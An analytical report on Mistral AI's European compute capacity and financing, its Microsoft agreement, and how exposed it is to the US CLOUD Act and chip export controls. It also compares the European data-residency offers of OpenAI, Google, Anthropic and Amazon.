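The agreement also puts two Mistral models into Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. They are Mistral Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, which extracts text from documents. Medium 3.5 is also in Copilot Studio, a tool for making AI assistants.

Customers can run Mistral's models on Azure or on Azure Local, Microsoft's cloud software installed on servers the customer controls. Azure Local can stay connected to Azure or work with no outside connection. If the Munich insurer chose a disconnected installation, the claimant's letter would never leave the insurer's servers, and neither Microsoft nor Mistral could cut off the model remotely. The insurer would still depend on Microsoft for updates and support. Disconnected installations became more attractive in June, when the United States paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

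Patience argues that the offline option adds little freedom for Medium 3.5, because anyone can already download its weights. Offering OCR 4 offline would be a bigger step, because it is proprietary and developers seldom let proprietary models run where they can't guard against copying. But Dastin mentions only Mistral's open models in connection with Azure Local, so a customer that wants to run OCR 4 offline would need to check that this is possible.

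Customers have less control when they use Mistral's machines through Azure. Langer (2026), in *Mistral Supplies Microsoft with European GPUs*, observes that the operational framework remains Microsoft's, and asks who is responsible if Mistral's capacity and Azure's control plane fail at the same time. For the insurer, a French company would run the hardware and an American one would manage the account. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, writes that the deal doesn't meet France's precise legal definition of "sovereign".

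Mistral gains access to Microsoft's sales staff, particularly for banks and manufacturers. The two companies will also pay for customers' trials and offer Azure credits. Langer warns that the credits lower the cost of starting but draw customers deeper into Microsoft's systems. He advises buyers to set a budget for testing Mistral's own service before they accept any credits. Microsoft also sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has no particular reason to favour Mistral. Patience concludes that Mistral is one of many options, even for sovereign work.

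### A loan for 13,800 chips

Mistral's lenders joined before Microsoft. The $830 million loan of March 2026 pays for the installation, operation and maintenance of the GB300 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. According to Linklaters, the seven lenders are the French banks Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis, plus HSBC and the Japanese bank MUFG.

Linklaters describes Mistral's loan as Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of GPUs. If a company doesn't repay an ordinary loan, the bank can usually claim against everything the company owns. A limited recourse lender relies mainly on one project's equipment, contracts and income. It can pursue the rest of the company only in circumstances listed in the contract, which often include a failure to finish construction. Banks have long financed toll roads and wind farms this way. The interest rate, length and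 guarantees of Mistral's loan are private.

The advantage for Mistral is that a badly performing cluster shouldn't bring down the whole company. The banks could take the chips, but normally not the research laboratory or the money raised from shareholders. Losing the chips would still hurt Mistral because it trains its own models on them.

The banks take on the risk that the chips lose their value quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chips cost $1 billion and Mistral repays a fifth of the $830 million each year. After two years it owes $498 million. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth $490 million by then, and the banks could recover almost all of the debt by selling them. If the chips lose 40% a year, they are worth $360 million, and a sale would leave the banks $138 million short.

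The banks therefore have to care more about the cluster's income than its resale value. Part of that income presumably comes from Mistral, which uses the cluster alongside its customers. If Mistral got into trouble, the cluster could lose one of its biggest users just when the banks needed its income. The project is probably less separate from the company than the form of the loan suggests.

Some of the lenders have other ties to Mistral. BNP Paribas and Bpifrance are shareholders, and HSBC is a customer. Bpifrance is also involved in the Fouju campus, and Caisse des Dépôts has committed to European Compute Units, so French public institutions are lending to Mistral, investing in it, buying from it and building with it. They have strong reasons to support the company through a bad year, but would also lose in several ways if it failed.

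### The September share sale

Samsung Electronics led the €3 billion round in September. The other leading investors were PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* describes the fund as the European Commission's. According to Mistral, the new investors included funds managed by BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. ASML and Nvidia bought more shares. Microsoft, which had invested in an earlier round, isn't among the investors named.

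Investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion before putting in €3 billion of new money. That is a little over 50% more than its September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, reported in Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). The Next Web writes that the valuation nearly doubled in twelve months, but the new figure of just over €21 billion includes the €3 billion. The new shares amount to roughly 14% of Mistral.

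The share sale doesn't appear to have put Mistral under American control. When a deputy asked in May whether Americans could buy the company, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that venture capital firms held less than 30% of it. He said Mistral turns down offers to buy it and wants to list on a stock exchange eventually. He added that he would have been happy to take European venture money, but that there wasn't any. The Scaleup Europe Fund's arrival suggests this has begun to change.

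Mistral's sales are much smaller than its plans. At the hearing, Mensch gave a revenue target of 1 billion by the end of 2026. Later reports clarify that this means $1 billion of annual recurring revenue, which is usually the latest month's recurring sales multiplied by twelve. Mistral could therefore reach the target with about $83 million of recurring sales in December, though its total revenue for the year would probably be well below $1 billion.

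According to a September report published by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, Mistral was on track to meet the target. The Paypers reported that Mensch expected to beat it after the new funding and partnerships but gave no new forecast. Mistral hasn't published the revenue it has earned so far. Because it planned to spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026, its sales can't pay for large data centres as well.

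### What 1 GW costs and what Mistral has

Mensch's estimate of $50 billion for 1 GW is slightly below the rate at Borlänge. The March loan works out at $30 billion per gigawatt if each of the 13,800 chips needs 2 kilowatts, but this is only a minimum for the project's cost, because banks rarely lend the full amount. At Mensch's price, the Bruyères expansion would cost $1.38 billion, and the loan would cover 60% of it.

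The money that Mistral is known to have raised since September 2025 is far below $50 billion.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Share sale, September 2025 | €1.7 billion, about $2 billion | Raised |
| Bank loan, March 2026 | $0.83 billion | Agreed |
| Share sale, September 2026 | €3 billion, about $3.4 billion | Raised |
| European Investment Bank loan | About €1 billion, or $1.1 billion | Under consideration in July 2026 |
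| Microsoft | Several billion dollars | Committed, payment dates not public |
| European Compute Units | Not public | Committed, according to The Next Web |

The two share sales and the bank loan come to about $6.2 billion, or 12% of the cost. The European loan would raise that to 15%. Both percentages overstate how much of the cost this money can cover, because Mistral also uses shareholders' money for research and has presumably spent much of what it raised in 2025.

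Mistral doesn't need the whole sum at the start. If banks lent 60% of the cost of every project, Mistral would have to find the other 40%, or $20 billion for the full gigawatt. The $5.4 billion from the two share sales could then support $13.5 billion of projects, or about 270 MW. That is close to the 277 MW at the sites Mistral has announced, so its finances and building plans are consistent. Landlords also pay for most of the buildings, which reduces what Mistral needs up front but leaves it with rent to pay.

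The money for the remaining 700 MW or so would have to come from new investors or the profits of the first sites. Mensch expects a gigawatt to bring in twice what it costs, but the $20 billion a year he has in mind is twenty times the revenue target for the end of 2026. He also assumes that Mistral sells the capacity as tokens, and it would probably earn less by renting bare machines to a company as large as Microsoft.

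Mensch and Mistral have given different accounts of how fast the capacity will grow. In May Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was aiming for 1 GW by 2029, but in August Mistral wrote "by 2030". The Paypers reported in September that he expected the capacity Mistral owns to roughly double over five years, which would take it from 44 MW to only 88 MW. If the 1 GW target still stands, a doubling can't be the whole plan. He may have been leaving out machines that Mistral leases, or the report may be mistaken.

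### Saudi Arabia and Singapore

Mistral presents Europe as the starting point for an approach it wants to sell elsewhere. On 24 August 2026, it announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi AI company. The two companies plan to develop cybersecurity and voice models, as well as advanced models that work well in Arabic. They also want to jointly sell AI to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia.

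The companies value the collaboration at "hundreds of millions of Euros" but don't say who will pay whom. Mistral "will explore" using HUMAIN's data centres for its local needs in Saudi Arabia, so it might rent data centre space there rather than build its own. The companies also caution that the outcome depends on later commercial agreements. It would be unwise to count this money as funding for the European gigawatt yet.

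The collaboration also shows that sovereignty depends on where the customer is. A Saudi ministry that uses Mistral's models on HUMAIN's machines gets local hardware, but its AI supplier is foreign, just as Microsoft is foreign to a French ministry. Open weights reduce dependence on the foreign supplier in both cases.

In Singapore, Mistral is mainly hiring. It is opening its Asia-Pacific headquarters there and plans to double its regional staff to 200 by 2027, according to *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* (Ang, 2026). Over 70% of its team there are scientists or engineers who work directly with customers. Its first Singaporean partner was the defence ministry, which first emailed Mistral in 2024. In November 2025, Mistral signed an agreement with the home affairs ministry's technology agency to work on video analysis, robotics and cybersecurity.

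Mistral's main competitors in open models in the region are Chinese. Singapore's national research programme built its latest language model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the bank OCBC runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek's. Mistral is betting that companies will pay for engineers to help them put models to use. If it is right, the Singapore office could bring in revenue without needing many of Mistral's scarce chips, since customers can run open models on their own machines.

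### Whether Microsoft's custom helps Europe

The best argument for renting to Microsoft is that it could make the European data centres affordable, because Microsoft's promise to rent helps Mistral to borrow, as European Compute Units do. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) argues that Microsoft provides a big customer before all the capacity exists, which European industrial projects often lack. Lenders also have little reason to doubt that Microsoft can pay.

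The share sale came about seven weeks after the Microsoft agreement, and Patience had called Microsoft's commitment very well timed for it. But the timing is only weak evidence that the commitment brought in the investors. On the day the agreement was announced, Reuters asked Mensch about a Bloomberg report that Mistral was already in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. The commitment may have reassured investors and raised the price slightly.

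Microsoft's payments could also support Mistral's research. Mensch puts the gross margin on hosted AI at about 50% and says it helps pay for training models. Some of Microsoft's spending on computing now goes to a European company. La Clé Publique makes a similar point about Nvidia. Europe would still import its chips, but it is better off doing that than also renting nearly all its computing from foreign companies.

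However, Mistral says computing capacity is scarce, and a chip that Microsoft is using can't serve a European hospital at the same time. The problem is worst in the next two years. If Microsoft takes 20 to 40 MW of the 77 MW at Mistral's three rented sites, 37 to 57 MW will be left for Mistral's own training, its API customers and the companies that have committed to European Compute Units.

More capacity is planned, but it may not arrive soon enough. According to La Clé Publique, Mistral has secured the first 96 MW of its capacity at Fouju from early 2028. Mensch also told the inquiry about an 80 MW centre planned in France for 2027. He didn't name the site and may have meant Fouju. If he meant a different site, the shortage would be much less severe.

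Mensch's testimony makes the deal awkward. He warned that American companies had the money to buy up Europe's spare electricity and use it for AI before European demand arrived, and that in two years it would be too late to respond. Ten weeks later he announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's capacity. He would probably reply that Mistral still runs the machines. At the hearing he argued that if Europe supplied only the electricity, 90% of the value would go elsewhere. Mistral keeps much more than the remaining 10% by renting out finished clusters. Microsoft can still profit by reselling the capacity through Azure, and it keeps the relationship with those customers.

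Mistral could also come to depend on Microsoft. Stanciuc reads the absence of a new shareholding as a careful response to the EU's earlier antitrust scrutiny of the two companies. Microsoft gains no extra votes, but a very large customer can have influence without them. If Microsoft's commitment is tied to one generation of chips, the company could move to newer machines elsewhere when Vera Rubin ages, leaving Mistral with old chips and unpaid loans. That possibility gives Microsoft bargaining power over price and priority, and makes its commitment less useful to lenders than a five-year commitment of the same value from a European company.

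The deal is therefore likely to help European customers more after Fouju opens in 2028 than before, when they have to share a small supply. Its value to them depends heavily on how much of the capacity Microsoft uses, which is undisclosed. Mistral could replace Microsoft with other customers over a few years if Microsoft used 10% of the eventual gigawatt, but would find it hard to refuse Microsoft's terms if it used half.

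## Which governments can reach the data or interrupt the service

A government can order a company that provides a hosted AI service to hand over customers' data, or it can interrupt the service, for instance by blocking the supply of chips. A supplier may be well protected against one of these but not the other. European customers worry mainly about the United States, because American companies dominate cloud computing and design most AI chips.

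### How the CLOUD Act works

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. The dispute reached the Supreme Court. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked whether an American email provider must disclose messages under its control even if it has chosen to keep them abroad. In March 2018, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which made the case moot, according to the legal paper *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020).

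The key provision is the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which applies to any provider of an "electronic communication service or remote computing service". American law defines a remote computing service as computer storage or processing offered to the public over a network, which fits an AI company's API well. Providers must preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

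Investigators still need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain data under the sentence. For the content of a message, they normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. American intelligence agencies have separate powers.

Under established law, investigators direct an order for data to the company that controls it, so the server's location doesn't determine which governments can reach the data. If Microsoft's staff in Seattle can retrieve a file from a server in Paris, US investigators don't have to enter the Paris data centre to get it.

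The meaning of "control" is less settled, because the Act doesn't define it. The same phrase appears in the rules for civil lawsuits, and Conflict of Laws' *Once More Unto the Breach of Extraterritorial Discovery Under Section 1782* cites rulings that a person under subpoena must produce documents held abroad. In these lawsuits, some American courts require a legal right to obtain the document, while others require only a practical ability to get it. How far either test applies to the CLOUD Act, especially between companies in the same group, is still largely a matter of lawyers' opinion.

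### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard two witnesses from Microsoft France. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data from UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools and town halls.

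The senators wanted Carniaux to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he conceded he couldn't. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

Carniaux's answer follows from the text of the Act. Microsoft provides the kind of service the Act covers, an American court can give orders to the parent company, and Microsoft controls the data centres that hold the French data. Carniaux admitted that he could give no guarantee, but he did not admit that Microsoft had handed over French data. His testimony isn't a court ruling, but a Microsoft lawyer had good reason to give a more reassuring answer if the law allowed one.

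Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the key, so that the provider has only unreadable data to hand over. This works badly for AI, because a model needs the readable text of a claimant's letter to summarise it. Unless the machine has special hardware that hides data from its operator, the provider has that text for at least a few seconds.

### Mistral's American connections

Mistral AI is a French company with its registered office in Paris and no American parent, so an American court can't reach its European data the way it can reach Microsoft's. But Mistral has several other connections to the United States.

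The US endpoint is the clearest case of government access. Its machines are in the United States, so American authorities can reach any data Mistral keeps there, and the parent company being French makes little difference. Customers concerned about this can use the European endpoint.

Mistral also appears to have an American subsidiary. The directory Europe Alternatives lists Mistral AI Inc., which was set up in California in January 2024 and has an office in Palo Alto. It concludes that American law reaches Mistral "indirectly", through data this subsidiary controls. That is a reasonable reading, but a subsidiary doesn't automatically control its parent's files. American prosecutors would have a stronger argument for demanding European customers' records if support staff in Palo Alto could open them, but it isn't public whether they can.

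The Act may also cover the French parent directly, because the text refers to "a provider" and not to an American one. Mistral sells to American customers and runs a service in the United States, so an American court might claim authority over the whole company. Lawyers disagree about how much business in the country is enough to justify that. A court that did claim authority could enforce its order against Mistral's American assets, even if it could not enter a data centre in France.

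The sub-processors may matter more than any of this. In May 2026, Europe Alternatives still listed Google as the main host for Mistral's inference, in Ireland by default. That entry may be out of date, since Mistral's own machines were in service by then. But if Google's machines process the insurer's letter, it is in the custody of an American company that the Act clearly covers.

Mistral has set itself a stricter standard. In May its head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the Assemblée nationale that a vague legal presence in a country isn't enough to make a cloud sovereign. She said that foreign entities must not control the company and that American jurisdiction, for example under the CLOUD Act, must never apply to the stored data. A European endpoint that relied on Google would not meet that standard.

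The contract gives customers only partial protection. Mistral AI may process personal data without the customer's instructions when "applicable laws" require it, and must tell the customer unless the law forbids that. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a similar exception only under the law of the EU or its member states. Mistral's wording has no such limit, though the company also promises to comply with data protection law. A cautious customer could ask for the GDPR's limit to be added to the contract.

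Zero data retention is the better defence, because Mistral can't hand over content it has deleted. Account and billing records would still exist, and the CLOUD Act covers those too.

### What European authorities can demand

European governments can still obtain data that is beyond the US government's reach. French investigators can require a company in France to hand over data for a criminal case, and French intelligence services can use separate powers to collect some data from telecoms and hosting companies.

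The EU's e-evidence regulation, which was due to apply from 18 August 2026, also lets authorities obtain data wherever it is stored. An authority in one member state can send an order directly to a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. It is unclear whether the regulation covers AI APIs, because it applies to data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of them.

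European jurisdiction still benefits the Munich insurer, because it can challenge an order in courts it knows, under laws its own country helped make. But an American company that uses Mistral's European endpoint brings its data within reach of governments that might otherwise have had no easy access to it.

### The GDPR and SecNumCloud

The GDPR allows a company to send personal data outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately, or if safeguards such as standard contract clauses are in place. The Commission has approved transfers to American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The GDPR therefore doesn't forbid Mistral from using Google.

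The GDPR restricts what a company may do when a foreign court orders it to disclose personal data. The order isn't enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, and the company needs a valid ground under the GDPR to make the transfer. A provider that does business in both the US and the EU can therefore face an American order to disclose data that EU law forbids it to disclose. Like Mistral's addendum, the GDPR covers only personal data.

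France has a stricter qualification, SecNumCloud, which its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. Besides security requirements, it has rules meant to protect the service from non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may not hold more than 24% each or 39% together.

Mistral could be close to the 39% limit. Mensch said in May that venture capital funds, none of them European, held less than 30% of the company. If they held almost 30%, the September share sale would have reduced that to about 26%. All other investors from outside the EU, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Samsung, could then hold about 13% before Mistral reached the limit. Their stakes aren't public. Europe Alternatives lists three security certifications for Mistral (SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701) but not SecNumCloud.

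The qualification matters most for public contracts. A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies to protect especially sensitive data in private clouds from foreign authorities. *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Latombe, 2025) examined a Senate-passed bill that would extend such requirements to local authorities. A Senate committee had narrowed the bill, partly because some local authorities would find compliance costly and technically difficult.

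### The Commission's eight objectives

The European Commission developed a broader test, the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, to choose cloud suppliers for the EU's own institutions. It divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full sovereignty). A service's overall level is the lowest it gets for any objective, so excellent security can't make up for poor legal protection. Buyers then use a separate weighted score to compare the offers that reach their minimum level.

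In April 2026 the European Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. According to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three winners reached SEAL-3, and a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, which uses services from Mistral, reached the minimum, SEAL-2. That grade is weak evidence about Mistral's own platform, because the Proximus offer runs on Google Cloud technology operated by European companies.

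The levels below are estimates, based on public information, for Mistral's European endpoint running one of Mistral's own models. An official assessor would have access to much more. The weights come from European Cloud (2026).

| Objective and weight | In Mistral's favour | Against, or unknown | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, 15% | Run from Paris, turns down takeover offers | Voting rights and guarantees of continuity unknown | SEAL-2 or 3 |
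| Legal, 10% | French parent, separate American company | American subsidiary and possibly American hosts | SEAL-2 |
| Data and AI, 10% | Models trained in Europe | Some transfers outside the region allowed, control of encryption keys unknown | SEAL-2 or lower |
| Operational, 15% | Open-weight models that other hosts can run | Location of support staff and subcontractors unknown | SEAL-2 or 3 |
| Supply chain, 20% | Mistral designs its own models and platform | Nvidia chips, rights to audit suppliers unknown | SEAL-2 |
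| Technology, 15% | Documented API, open weights | American chips, share of open-source software unknown | SEAL-2 or 3 |
| Security and compliance, 10% | Recognised certifications, audits allowed | Required security grade and location of security team unknown | Unknown |
| Environment, 5% | Life-cycle study with France's environment agency | Independent audit of current sites unknown | SEAL-2 or higher |

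Mistral's service would therefore probably get SEAL-2 overall, but could fall short of it. It is weakest on the data and AI objective. SEAL-2 requires full control of the data, including encryption, location and deletion, and the criteria call for strict confinement to Europe "with no fallback to third countries". Mistral's public terms don't offer that, though a negotiated contract might.

The choice of model also affects the grade, because SEAL-3 requires AI designed in the EU. A customer that runs one of Z.ai's GLM models on the same machines couldn't reach SEAL-3.

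Nvidia's chips probably don't hold Mistral back, since the three SEAL-3 winners also depend on imported chips. The Commission acknowledges that SEAL-4 isn't relevant today because no supplier can avoid foreign hardware. Mistral would gain more from running European inference entirely on its own machines and ending the exceptions for transfers than from replacing those chips. Its planned endpoint on infrastructure it controls would be a step towards this.

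### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's framework is a purchasing tool that other buyers may copy or ignore. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would make similar tests compulsory for cloud services sold to public bodies. The proposed law has four levels, which lawyers at Covington summarise in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Almost every cloud provider to the public sector would have to meet level 1, and governments would decide after risk assessments which services need a higher level.

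| Level | Main requirements | Likely difficulty for Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | European endpoint may use Norway or Switzerland, some account data may sit elsewhere |
| 2 | Staff and infrastructure in the EU, EU security certificate, strict separation from subsidiaries abroad | American subsidiary, possible use of American hosts |
| 3 | Owned and controlled in the EU, with exceptions for approved countries | Probably small, but full shareholdings aren't public |
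| 4 | Control of all software, with no foreign company controlling its development | Nvidia's software |

Mistral's ownership would therefore help it at level 3, where an American cloud company would need its home country to qualify for an exception. But Mistral would first have to meet the requirements about where its data, staff and machines are.

Buyers can't yet rely on the proposal as a guide. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. BILL (2026), a legislation tracker, listed it at first reading on 16 June, and Covington's lawyers expect the sovereignty levels to be one of the main political battles. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would apply one year after it enters into force. Even if both institutions approved it in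 December 2026, public bodies wouldn't have to follow it until about the start of 2028.

Operators of essential services such as energy and health care, including private companies, could carry out the same assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory in particular sectors.

### Who could interrupt the service

Running the insurer's letter through Nvidia's chips doesn't let Nvidia read it, so Mistral's dependence on Nvidia mainly creates a risk of interruption. The same is true of its dependence on Digital Realty, its American landlord at Les Ulis. If the US government forced Digital Realty to stop serving Mistral, Mistral would lose 10 of the 77 MW at its three rented sites.

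An American cloud host is a greater danger because it can close an account within hours. If Google still runs part of Mistral's European inference, that part could stop almost at once. Closed American models carry the same risk because customers have no copy of the weights to run instead. The June pause on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models was an example.

American export rules work more slowly. They can require a licence to send advanced chips to a particular country or buyer, and they can still apply if the owner wants to move the chips to another country. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have left France and Sweden free to buy advanced AI chips but limited sales to other EU members, including Poland. The government withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Mistral's sites would have been in unrestricted countries, but the rule showed that Washington was prepared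 to divide the EU's single market.

#### Chips that Mistral already has

The machines at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep running under a new export ban. Installed chips perform calculations without authorisation from Nvidia each time, and the software already on them would still work, so Mistral would notice little at first.

The problems would build up over time. Nvidia supplies the low-level software that makes its chips usable for AI, and without updates Mistral couldn't get Nvidia's fixes for new security flaws. New kinds of model might also run poorly on old software. Mistral's engineers could work around some of these problems, but they couldn't rewrite code that Nvidia keeps closed.

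Broken parts would be harder to replace. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the working GB300s at Bruyères failed each year and Mistral could get no spares. Of the original 13,800, about 11,800 would still work after three years and 10,700 after five. The loss would be serious but gradual, so Mistral could put its most important customers first and the others would have time to move.

#### Chips that it still has to buy

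Future supply is much more vulnerable because over 95% of the chips Mistral needs for its 1 GW target have yet to arrive. A ban in 2027 would stop most of the planned growth but leave the insurer's daily requests running. The companies that have committed to European Compute Units would bear much of the harm.

Shortages, as well as politics, threaten supply. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that the industry was short of chips, memory, motherboards, hard disks and the helium used to make semiconductors. Mistral could therefore wait a long time for machines even with the US government's full goodwill.

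The French government can also interrupt supply. Mensch said that export controls cover Mistral's work for the armed forces of France and its allies, because the technology has both civilian and military uses. Singapore's defence ministry also works with Mistral, and a policy change in Paris may be as much of a risk to it as one in Washington.

### Whether American chips make sovereignty an illusion

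The Next Web cites one of its contributors, who argued in May that renting GPU capacity reinforces an illusion of sovereignty as long as the chips are American. Owning the machines only partly solves this, because the owner still has to buy the next generation from Nvidia. Switching suppliers wouldn't help much, because the main alternatives are also American, or Chinese. Mensch himself told the inquiry that Europe obviously couldn't compete without depending on non-European companies.

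He replied that sovereignty should mean leverage, not isolation. He argued that a continent that imports all its digital services has nothing to bargain with, but can negotiate if it makes some of them and exports others. Europe has one very strong source of leverage in ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Nvidia's chips depend on those machines, so a long American embargo against Europe would be risky for both sides. But this leverage is hard to use, because withholding the machines would hurt ASML and Europe's own chip supply, and the Dutch government has previously restricted ASML's exports at Washington's urging.

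La Clé Publique argues more modestly that a country doesn't have to produce every transistor as long as it keeps enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice. This seems right for the machines that Mistral already runs. If a customer rents from an American cloud, a court can order the provider to hand over the customer's data, and a political decision can cut off its service. If the customer uses Mistral's own machines in France, its data is much harder for an American court to reach, and it would have years to adapt to a chip embargo.

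Those years are useful only if Europe uses them to find other chips, and nobody in Europe yet sells comparable ones. The objection is therefore much stronger against the gigawatt of capacity planned for 2030 than against the 44 MW near Paris.

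## How other suppliers and the EU meet the same need

In late 2026, a European bank or ministry could have its AI requests processed in Europe without buying from Mistral. It could use the European services of the large American suppliers, rent an open-weight model from another European cloud company, or run one on its own machines. The EU is also helping to pay for large computing sites.

In the table, "surcharge" means the extra cost over the supplier's global price, and a dash marks a term that a buyer should check with the supplier.

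| Offer | Processing | Storage | Operator | Parent's country | Models | Surcharge | Uptime promise | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, European endpoint | EU and EFTA | Location unclear | Mistral | France | Mistral's own, apparently GLM-5.3 | 10% | 99.5% or 99.9% with Priority Tier | Built-in tools, Agents, Batch, Files |
| OpenAI, European address | EEA and Switzerland | EEA and Switzerland | OpenAI | United States | Up to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 | 10% | 99.9% with Scale Tier, older models | GPT-6.2, Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra |
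| Anthropic, own API | United States or worldwide | United States | Anthropic | United States | Claude | 10% for US only | – | Any European option |
| Google Cloud, EU endpoint | EU | Location the customer picks | Google | United States | Some Gemini and Claude models | 10% on newer Gemini models | – | Models offered only globally |
| Amazon, ordinary EU regions | EU, or one region for some models | – | Amazon | United States | Claude Opus 5.5, Nova 2 Lite | None for routing, some models cheaper globally | – | Claude Fable 5.1 |
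| Amazon, European Sovereign Cloud | Germany | EU | Amazon, from within the EU | United States | Nova Pro, Nova Lite | – | – | Current Claude models |
| Microsoft, EU data zone | EU | – | Microsoft | United States | OpenAI's models | – | 99.9% | – |
| Open models on European clouds | Host's data centres | Depends on host | The host | France, Sweden, Germany and others | GLM-5.3 and other open models | Host sets its own price | Depends on host | Most closed models |
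| Own machines | Customer's premises | Customer's premises | The customer | The customer's own | Open-weight models | None, but hardware and staff | None | Most closed models |

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's European service is the closest match to Mistral's. When customers use its European address, OpenAI processes and stores their content in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Account data and usage records may leave the region, as they may at Mistral. But OpenAI's service supports far more features, including web search, code execution, stored files and overnight batches, while Mistral's regional customers get only function calling.

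OpenAI's service is harder to get than Mistral's. A customer has to ask the sales team, get approval for one of several limits on data retention, and sign a contract amendment. Mistral sells its European region to anyone and handles zero data retention as a separate request. OpenAI's procedure is slower, but customers have to settle retention before they start, so a bank is less likely to find that a letter processed in Europe was then kept in a monitoring log for a month. OpenAI can still withdraw the stricter controls for particular models and customers, and its staff may then read flagged content if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

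Buyers also have to check what a region includes. OpenAI stores data in the United Kingdom for customers who choose that region, but it doesn't commit to running the model there. A London bank could therefore store its data in Britain and still send every request abroad for processing.

Anthropic's own API has no European option. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers can restrict inference to the United States or let it run anywhere, but can store data only in the United States. *Where are your servers located?* says that Anthropic may by default send traffic to the US, Europe, Asia and Australia. For processing in Europe, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* directs customers to the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the bank also has to sign with one of those companies.

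Each answer from Anthropic comes with a field that gives the region where the model ran, whereas the logs of Mistral's European customers record only the region they asked for. The field is still Anthropic's own statement, but it would show if a setting had sent a request to the wrong region.

Google promises to process requests to its EU endpoint within the EU. Google Cloud also processes certain models within a single country, such as France or Germany. That could suit the hospital that has to keep patient records in France, if Google processes the model it wants there. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can keep processing for Claude Opus 5 inside its Stockholm or Irish region, but not its Paris region, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

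#### New models reach Europe late

Customers of all three of these American suppliers may have to do without some of the best models if they insist on European processing. OpenAI's price list *Flagship models* includes GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but neither is on OpenAI's list of models for the European address. A bank that uses that address has to choose GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

On Amazon's ordinary cloud, customers can keep Claude Opus 5.5 processing within the EU, but to use the more powerful Claude Fable 5.1 from a European region, they must accept processing anywhere in the world. In Google's workplace assistant, Gemini 3.6 Flash is available to European users only through the global region. According to Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*, an administrator outside that region who turns the model on must accept a warning that its traffic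 goes to the global region.

Mistral's regional customers also have to check which models they can use, but Mistral has less reason to make Europeans wait for new models because its main data centres are in Europe. For a ministry that can't send its data outside Europe, the fair comparison is between Mistral's best regional model and the American models available in Europe, which may be a generation behind the newest.

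### Amazon's separate European cloud

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud goes further than a regional endpoint because it is a separate cloud. Its infrastructure and operations are entirely within the EU, and Amazon designed it to run independently of its other regions. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports an investment of €7.8 billion, about two and a half times what Mistral raised in September.

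Separation helps with the control-plane problem, because a cloud that operates independently within the EU has to keep account records and access keys there. But Amazon is still a US company, so a ministry worried about the CLOUD Act would have to ask it the question that the French senators put to Microsoft.

Amazon's Sovereign Cloud offers few models. For its region in Germany, Amazon's documentation lists two of the company's own language models, Nova Pro and Nova Lite, and none of the Claude 5.5 models. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, reported Amazon's announcement that it will add Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon promised them "in the coming months", but its documentation doesn't yet list Nova 2 Lite for that region.

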